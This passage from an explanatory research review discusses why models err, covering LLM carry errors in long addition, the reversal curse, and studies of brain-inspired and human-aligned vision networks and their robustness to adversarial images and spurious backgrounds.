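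Other work suggests that the exact path depends on how models encode numbers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), researchers have found that models represent numbers partly as waves that repeat at regular intervals. A wave that repeats every ten numbers works like a dial with ten marks. Moving nine marks forward from 6 leads to 5, whatever the tens digits are. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists such a "clock" as evidence that models use an algorithm rather than a collection of separate rules. The two descriptions are compatible because a model could use the dial for the last digit and still need a rough estimate for the rest.

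### Where long sums go wrong

A model can write 95 as a single token, but the answer to a long sum takes many tokens, and the model writes the leading digits first. It therefore has to compute any carry into those digits before it has written the digits to their right.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made some mistakes by 20 digits. Other prompts did not improve accuracy significantly.

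Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was the close carry, in which a model carries a 1 when a column adds up to only 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, the last three digits of 3,482 and 2,517 add up to 999, so nothing carries and the answer is 5,999, but those of 3,482 and 2,518 add up to 1,000, so a 1 carries and the answer is 6,000. A model that only estimates the sum of the last three digits could easily confuse the two cases.

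"Close enough?" describes a similar explanation by Wen and colleagues, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looked for this in the activations. When a model made a carry error, its activations lay close to the boundary with the neighbouring digit, while those for other errors were scattered farther away. The paper infers which carry the model used from the wrong digit it wrote. For example, if a column's digits add up to 4, the correct carry is 1 and the model writes 4 instead of 5, the paper infers that it used a carry of 0. This assumes that the model added the column's digits correctly, so the inference alone cannot prove that the carry was at fault, but the position of the activations is additional evidence that it was.

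Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors occur largely independently of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n .$$

A small error rate on close carries is enough to make long sums unreliable. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 50-digit sum has about ten. A model that gets 2% of close carries wrong would get all ten right about 82% of the time. At 100 digits, the figure would be about 67%.

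The other common mistake was misalignment, in which the model adds one number as if it were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might add 5,555,550 and 123,456. Tokens seem to contribute. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three digits, and Gemini by one. Bie and colleagues also cite Singh and Strouse, who found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced the groups to start from the right. The separators changed only how the model received the numbers, so the encoding must have caused some of the errors.

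Models can avoid most of these mistakes by using tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate at all lengths when it could run code, and failed only when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Writing out each column and its carry should also help, because the model then doesn't have to anticipate carries. Neither method changes how the model encodes numbers internally. Bie and colleagues tested models that have since been replaced, so their results do not show how well newer models add without tools.

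### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Some models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, even though comparing two decimals requires no carrying. The same digits can also stand for dates or Bible verses, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. One proposed explanation is that neurons related to these other meanings become active and interfere with the comparison.

Transluce's interface lets users test this by suppressing those neurons, which reportedly corrects Llama's answer. The reader who corrected the count in "berry" says in the comment on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders* that the two fixes are similar.

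A corrected answer is weak evidence here because the question has only two plausible answers, so any disturbance that changes the wrong one will produce the right one. The claim would be more convincing if suppressing the same neurons also corrected the answers for pairs such as 7.5 and 7.12, without introducing errors on pairs such as 7.5 and 7.62, where the number with more digits is larger. It would also be more convincing if suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons did not have the same effect.

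The example is from an older model, and newer ones may no longer make the mistake. A model can also avoid it by writing the numbers as 9.80 and 9.11 before comparing them, or by using a program to subtract one from the other.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot answer who Mary Stone's husband is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They found it both in existing models and in models they trained on new facts. It affects facts stored in a model's weights, not facts given in the prompt.

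Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that models fail at reversed facts because they do not connect two representations of the same person. When Mary Stone is the subject of a sentence, the early layers build a representation of her from her name. When she is the answer, the later layers build one to produce her name. If the two differ, learning "Tom's wife is Mary Stone" teaches the model nothing about Mary as a subject.

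To test this, they created artificial people and six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". The training data stated every fact about one group in both directions, so a model could learn the rule. It stated each fact about another group in only one direction, and they tested the model on the reverse.

In one version, the model used a separate embedding for each person and relation instead of a name. Wang and Sun measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct answer in the model's ranking. If the correct answer comes first 90% of the time and second 10% of the time, the result is 0.95. Ordinary transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These figures are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported the best score each model reached on the test questions during training.

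In another version, each person's name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten people shared each token. The transformers got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, regardless of depth. Both versions used the same kinds of facts and relations between people, so a lack of reversed examples cannot explain the difference.

Wang and Sun suggest that shared names cause a second problem during learning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the hidden activations that their names produce in the layer before. In a simplified calculation, one training step with step size $\eta$ changes $a$ by

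$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

Because of the second term, learning about one person also changes the representation of the other. If $\|\alpha\|^2$ and $\|\beta\|^2$ are both 1 and $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is 0.5, learning a fact about Tom Smith moves the representation of Tom Jones half as far as it moves Tom Smith's.

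They then changed the model to address each problem. To make the representations consistent, they trained it to predict the early layers' representation of the answer instead of the answer's name. To keep people separate, they used a memory layer, which gives each name practically its own entry.

| Input | What the model predicts | Separate entries for people | Result on reversed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
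| Embeddings for people | The person | Yes | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Names | The name | No | 0.0% correct |
| Names | The name | Yes | Fails |
| Names | The person's representation | No | Partial success, worse in deeper models |
| Names | The person's representation | Yes | Much better, slightly worse with more layers |

Separate entries helped only when the model also predicted representations, so Wang and Sun consider inconsistency the main obstacle. An ordinary version of the memory layer with almost the same number of parameters did much worse, so extra capacity does not explain the layer's benefit. Performance fell when more people shared each name token, to nearly zero in some of the deeper models.

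This is good evidence that the way a model encodes people affects whether it can reverse facts. It is less direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, because predicting representations also changes the training objective. The new design also requires researchers to know in advance where the model represents each person and to assume that every name refers to a different person. Separate entries would make learning harder if the data included nicknames or synonyms.

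The experiments used small transformers, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still have this problem. Testing this would require facts that the training text states in only one direction, which is hard to guarantee for famous people. A search tool can get around the reversal curse by putting the original sentence in the prompt. Written-out reasoning may also help if the model generates Tom Smith as a candidate and then retrieves his wife's name. With either workaround, the stored fact would still work in only one direction.

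### Rare answers and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes such failures to language models being trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. A model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is likely text and when the task is common. This may partly explain the lower accuracy on school problems with changed numbers. For reversed facts, the explanation is that training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" rewards the model for predicting Mary after Tom, but never Tom after Mary.

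The influence of a likely answer resembles Bayes' rule, in which the probability of an answer $y$ given some evidence $e$ is

$$P(y \mid e) \propto P(e \mid y)\,P(y).$$

Suppose a model is decoding a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct word is rare, and the model's internal computation favours it over a common word by 3 to 1. But the common word is ten times as likely in ordinary text, so the model wrongly outputs the common word. If the computation had favoured the rare word by 100 to 1, the model would have answered correctly. On this view, common answers cause the most errors when the internal computation is uncertain, so the data and the representation can both contribute to the same mistake.

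Shift ciphers can help test the two explanations. Shifting each letter 12 places in the alphabet is no harder than shifting it 13 places, but the 13-place shift, called rot-13, is much more common online. If the training data explain the errors, models should do better at rot-13. If models fail only because they cannot retrieve letters from tokens, they should do equally badly at both.

Almost no long sums appear in the training text, so the frequency of the answers cannot explain why errors cluster where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Nor can it easily explain why GPT-5 is better at adding 39-digit numbers than 38-digit ones, since longer numbers are, if anything, rarer. An imprecise carry signal and the grouping of digits into tokens explain these patterns better.

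More suitable training data can still prevent carry errors. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) trained small transformers, with at most about 10 million parameters, on sums that included extra examples of difficult carries. These transformers reached near-perfect accuracy. The paper also tested 180 public language models on numbers of up to 15 digits, and only 7% got the highest score for addition. The small transformers were trained only on arithmetic, so a general model might need far more examples. Their success fits both explanations, because practice on difficult carries could teach a transformer to represent carries more precisely.

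## Do networks with more human-like representations make fewer of these mistakes?

If a network's representation causes its mistakes, a better representation should reduce them. People recognise a cow on a beach and ignore tiny changes to an image's pixels, so several research groups have tried to make networks represent images more like people or monkeys do. These experiments are most informative when the training images stay the same.

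### A first stage modelled on the visual cortex

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing, respond to edges at a particular angle and place. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well the activations of 30 image classifiers predicted the responses of 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks that predicted these responses better were also more accurate on images altered to fool them. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks that had been trained on such images.

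To find out whether the similarity itself helps, the researchers replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a fixed model of V1. This model applies filters that respond to stripes of various angles and widths. Half of its units work like ReLUs, while the other half respond to a stripe pattern regardless of where its light and dark bands fall. The model adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activation, because real neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture.

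The researchers trained the remaining layers on the same ImageNet images and with the same procedure as an ordinary ResNet-50, so only the network's design and representation differed. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, attacked images, and images with distortions such as blur. The figures for the version without noise come from the differences reported in the paper.

| Network | Unaltered images | Tiny attacks | Distorted images |
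|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With the V1 model | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With the V1 model, no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The V1 model tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four points. Removing the noise eliminated most of this gain, even though the model predicted the monkeys' neurons about equally well with or without it. Choosing the filters' properties at random, instead of matching the mix found in monkeys, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack. So similarity to V1, as the researchers measured it, cannot explain why the network was robust.

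The average unit has a response of 0.324, so its noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57. If an attack raises that response by 0.1, later layers can hardly detect the change from this unit alone. However, adding noise to the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full model's improvement across attacks and distortions, so the filters and the noise work better together. When Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise after training, more than half of the gain in robustness remained, so training with noise had changed what the later layers learned.

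*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that noisy networks and adversarially trained ones are robust in different ways. Noise spreads the activations for each image into a cloud, and the cloud for an image overlaps the cloud for its attacked version. The paper also found that noise has competing effects on the representation, which produce a trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ordinary images.

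The attacks in the table were weak. They changed each colour value by at most 1 of 255 steps, or stayed within similarly small limits on two other distance measures. RobustBench allows 4 steps on ImageNet and generally excludes networks whose output varies at random. Because noise could hide the network's weaknesses from the attacker, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each iteration of the attack. Stronger attacks eventually reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

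The V1 model barely helped with distorted images. To address this, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) also simulates the processing that comes before the cortex, and reports greater robustness to common distortions.

### Training with recordings from monkeys

Instead of building a model of the cortex by hand, researchers can train a network to imitate recordings from it. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) did this in *Monkey upload* with recordings from V1 and two later areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with the loss

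$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, L_{\text{alignment},k},$$

where $k$ runs over the three areas. Each alignment term compares one part of the network with the monkeys' responses to the same pictures. The network therefore received extra data, since neither the recordings nor the pictures that the monkeys saw are part of CIFAR-100.

The researchers tried three alignment losses and tested each network on 19 kinds of distortion. The best loss, VICReg, significantly improved accuracy on four of them: changed contrast, changed saturation, fog and frost. InfoNCE helped only with contrast according to the paper's results, although the abstract lists two improvements. The third loss, which maximises correlations, helped with none.

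As a control, Jain and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. With VICReg, this significantly lowered accuracy on nine distortions, including contrast, fog and frost. They conclude that the network learned something from the monkeys' responses to particular pictures, beyond the general benefit of an extra penalty.

This comparison can be misleading because training on mismatched recordings may itself lower accuracy. With the loss that maximises correlations, shuffling the recordings lowered accuracy on every distortion, but the correct recordings had not improved on ordinary training. On the contrast, fog and frost distortions, VICReg with the correct recordings beat both ordinary training and the shuffled version, which is better evidence that the correct recordings help. However, the network classified only about 45% of unaltered images correctly,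 so the result may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

Jain and colleagues did not test adversarial examples. They cite a 2022 study by Dapello and colleagues in which aligning a larger network with the inferior temporal cortex made it more robust to attacks and more humanlike in its behaviour.

### Training on people's judgements of similarity

Brain recordings are scarce, but it is easy to ask people which pictures look alike. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Given a dog, a fish and a truck, most people would choose the truck. The researchers found that networks represent fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. For example, one network represented lizards much like some plants and fruits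 because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Take a large image encoder as a teacher, and fit a linear transformation of its representation to people's choices on an existing set of pictures.
2. Sort the ImageNet pictures into clusters with the transformed representation, then form sets of three with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
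3. Train other networks, the students, to match the teacher's judgements of these sets, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, a network's probability that these two belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where $k$ is the third picture and $\tau$ controls how decisive the choice is. With similarities of 2 for dog and fish and 0 for the other pairs, and $\tau = 1$, the truck is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. Students learn to match the probabilities as well as the choices, so they also learn which cases people find uncertain.

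On a new set of broad comparisons, an ordinary ImageNet classifier's agreement with the majority human choice rose from 36% to 68%. Guessing would give 33%, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

The aligned networks also did better on unfamiliar data. The researchers froze four networks and fitted new readouts to ten sets of images, using one labelled picture per class. Alignment improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. It improved all the networks on tests where a class contains different kinds of object than in training, such as poodles instead of Dalmatians for "dog". On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

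The average gains in the supplement to the study's 2024 preprint are smaller, at 5.6 points on ImageNet-A and 2.6 points across several ImageNet test sets. Accuracy on distorted images rose by 1.8 points on average, but fell slightly for some networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues would expect this, because clearer concepts should not help much when blur or noise causes the error.

The paper also compares an aligned network with an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one, taking the figures for the last two from another survey. On ImageNet-A, the aligned network reached 15.2%, the ordinary one 11.3% and the adversarially trained one 8.8%. On drawings and other artistic versions of objects, the figures were 40.2%, 32.8% and 50.7%, in the same order. The survey's figures may not be comparable with the paper's own. On distorted images, the same table gives 72.3% for the aligned network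 and 34.3% for the ordinary one, a gap of 38 points, while the average gain from alignment was 1.8 points.

None of these tests involves tiny changes computed to fool a network, so they do not show whether alignment protects against adversarial examples.

AligNet changed the training data as well as the representation. The ImageNet classifier had already trained on the same photographs, but not on the teacher's judgements, which reflected both human preferences and whatever else the teacher had learned. To separate these influences, the researchers also trained students on the judgements of the original teacher, without the transformation fitted to people's choices. This alone raised the classifier's agreement with people on broad comparisons from 36% to 56%, so copying a stronger network accounts for more than half of the gain.

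A student's better accuracy on unfamiliar data might also come partly from copying a stronger network. But the encoder used as the teacher also improved consistently on the tests with new kinds of object after the researchers applied AligNet to it, although by less than the other networks. It had no stronger network to copy, so the human judgements probably helped. The extra training on ImageNet pictures may have helped too, because these tests use ImageNet pictures.

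### Images that only the network recognises

A network may classify photographs as people do but use very different features. Researchers can look for such differences with metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system processes in the same way. For example, two mixtures of different wavelengths of light can look the same yellow to people.

Networks have metamers because their layers discard information. If a layer computes only $h = x_1 + x_2$, the inputs (3, 1) and (−10, 14) both give 4, and no later layer can distinguish them. A ResNet-50 reduces about 150,000 input values to 2,048 activations before its readout, so it must discard many differences between images. This is useful if people also ignore those differences, such as changes in an object's lighting or position.

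Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Using a method similar to the one Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild their training images, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until it produced almost the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer of the network. The network also had to give the new image the same label as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories.

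The researchers tested ten visual networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People usually recognised metamers made from early layers, but they did little better than guessing on those made from the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. The results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks that recognise spoken words.

An adversarial example shows that a network is sensitive to something people ignore. In a metamer, the whole visible shape of an animal can disappear without changing the network's late activations, so the network must be ignoring differences that people need to recognise the animal and responding to patterns in the noise that people cannot interpret. The starting noise affects how metamers look, as it did for the perceptual manifolds of Salvatore and colleagues, but if the network ignored only what people ignore,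 people would recognise a metamer made from any starting image.

When people could not recognise a network's metamers, those metamers were usually hard for other networks to recognise too. If the task or the training images determined what a network ignores, networks trained on ImageNet would recognise each other's metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks do not, in addition to those its task requires it to ignore. This is evidence that the training data leave much of the representation undetermined.

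These blind spots may not cause ordinary mistakes, because a camera will hardly ever produce a metamer. A representation can also be human-like by one measure and not by another. Three of the first five networks tested ranked among the top four on a standard measure of how well networks predict the responses of neurons, yet people could not recognise metamers made from their late layers. Some changes to training or design made a network's metamers easier to recognise without making the network more robust or better at predicting brain responses.

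### Are monkeys and people also easy to fool?

Researchers who train networks to imitate the brain assume that the brain's representations are more robust than a network's. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this by developing a way to compute adversarial changes for neurons in the visual system of monkeys. They found that the neurons were about as sensitive to these changes as adversarially trained networks.

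If this is right, copying the responses of such neurons more exactly may not make a network more robust than adversarial training already does. It would also mean that sensitive neurons do not necessarily lead to wrong decisions. One possible reason is that a change computed for one neuron may have little effect on most others, so an animal that combines the responses of many neurons could still recognise the object. The brain's advantage would then lie partly in how it reads its representation. Guo and colleagues compared the sensitivity of neurons, not the decisions of animals, so their result does not show that monkeys are as easy to fool as networks.

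Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small image changes made to fool networks also shift people's choices in the same direction. The effect is slight, so the altered images still count as adversarial examples. But it suggests that some of the patterns networks use also weakly influence people, which would fit the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that these patterns are real features of images.

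People can sometimes guess a network's wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, some of the images were handwritten digits in which an attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels. Such changes are easy to see, so these results do not show that people respond to subtle patterns. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the network was weak and varied greatly across people and images. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. People seem to have made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

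### Robustness to attacks and reliance on backgrounds

Dapello and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks, and all three predicted V1 responses better than any ordinary network. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training makes networks rely more on backgrounds. If one defect in the representation caused both adversarial examples and errors from spurious cues, adversarial training should have made networks rely less on them.

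They explain why with a linear model. Suppose a shape feature $s$ always equals the correct answer $y$, and a background feature $b$ also equals $y$ in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) both predict $y$ perfectly. If an attacker can change the two features by a total straight-line length of $\varepsilon$, the prediction shifts by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector:

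$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2} = \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac14 + \tfrac14} \approx 0.71\,\varepsilon .$$

Adversarial training favors the second set of weights because an attacker has to divide the change between two features. But if the background is reversed, so that $b = -y$, the second model predicts ½$y$ − ½$y$ = 0, while the first is still correct.

The result is different if the attacker can change each feature separately by up to $\varepsilon$. The maximum shift is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so using the background offers no advantage. It helps if the background varies on a larger scale than the shape. For example, if $b = 3y$, weights of ½ and 1/6 still predict $y$, but the maximum shift is only $0.67\varepsilon$.

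To see whether this happens in real networks, the researchers tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets and two ordinary ones. All were trained on ImageNet, but the adversarially trained networks used adversarially altered images, so the two groups differed in training data as well as representations. For half of the 20, the alterations were limited in Euclidean length, and for the other half, in how much each colour value could change.

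One test places objects on new backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ten networks trained against changes of limited length lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten trained against changes with a limit on each value. The ResNet-50 trained against the longest changes lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. These results match the linear model, in which a limit on length gives a stronger incentive to use the background than a limit on each value does.

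The same happened on Waterbirds, where the researchers froze each network and fitted a new readout. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten networks trained with a limit on length and for six of the other ten. Adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy than expected on household objects photographed in unusual places and positions. On images with blur or noise, which leave the background in place, their accuracy fell only in proportion to their lower accuracy on ordinary images.

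A spurious cue can even make a network more robust to attacks. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour shift, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. When the test images had the same link between colour and class, networks trained with a more reliable colour cue were more accurate under attack. The gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images. The experiment changed the training data, so it does not isolate the effect of the representation.

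These results are evidence against the idea that one defect causes both kinds of mistake and that fixing it would remove both. The causes could still overlap, since ordinary training rewards networks for using both fragile patterns and backgrounds. Adversarial training makes fragile patterns less useful, so the network may rely more on backgrounds, which are large and hard to change with a tiny attack. The trade-off also doesn't have to hold for every method, since people cope well with both tiny changes and unusual backgrounds.

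The Waterbirds test also doesn't show whether adversarial training damages the representation of the birds. The new readouts were fitted to the original, unbalanced training set, so they could use the background to help predict the label. Refitting the readouts on balanced data would show whether the adversarially trained networks have lost useful bird features or only give those features too little weight.
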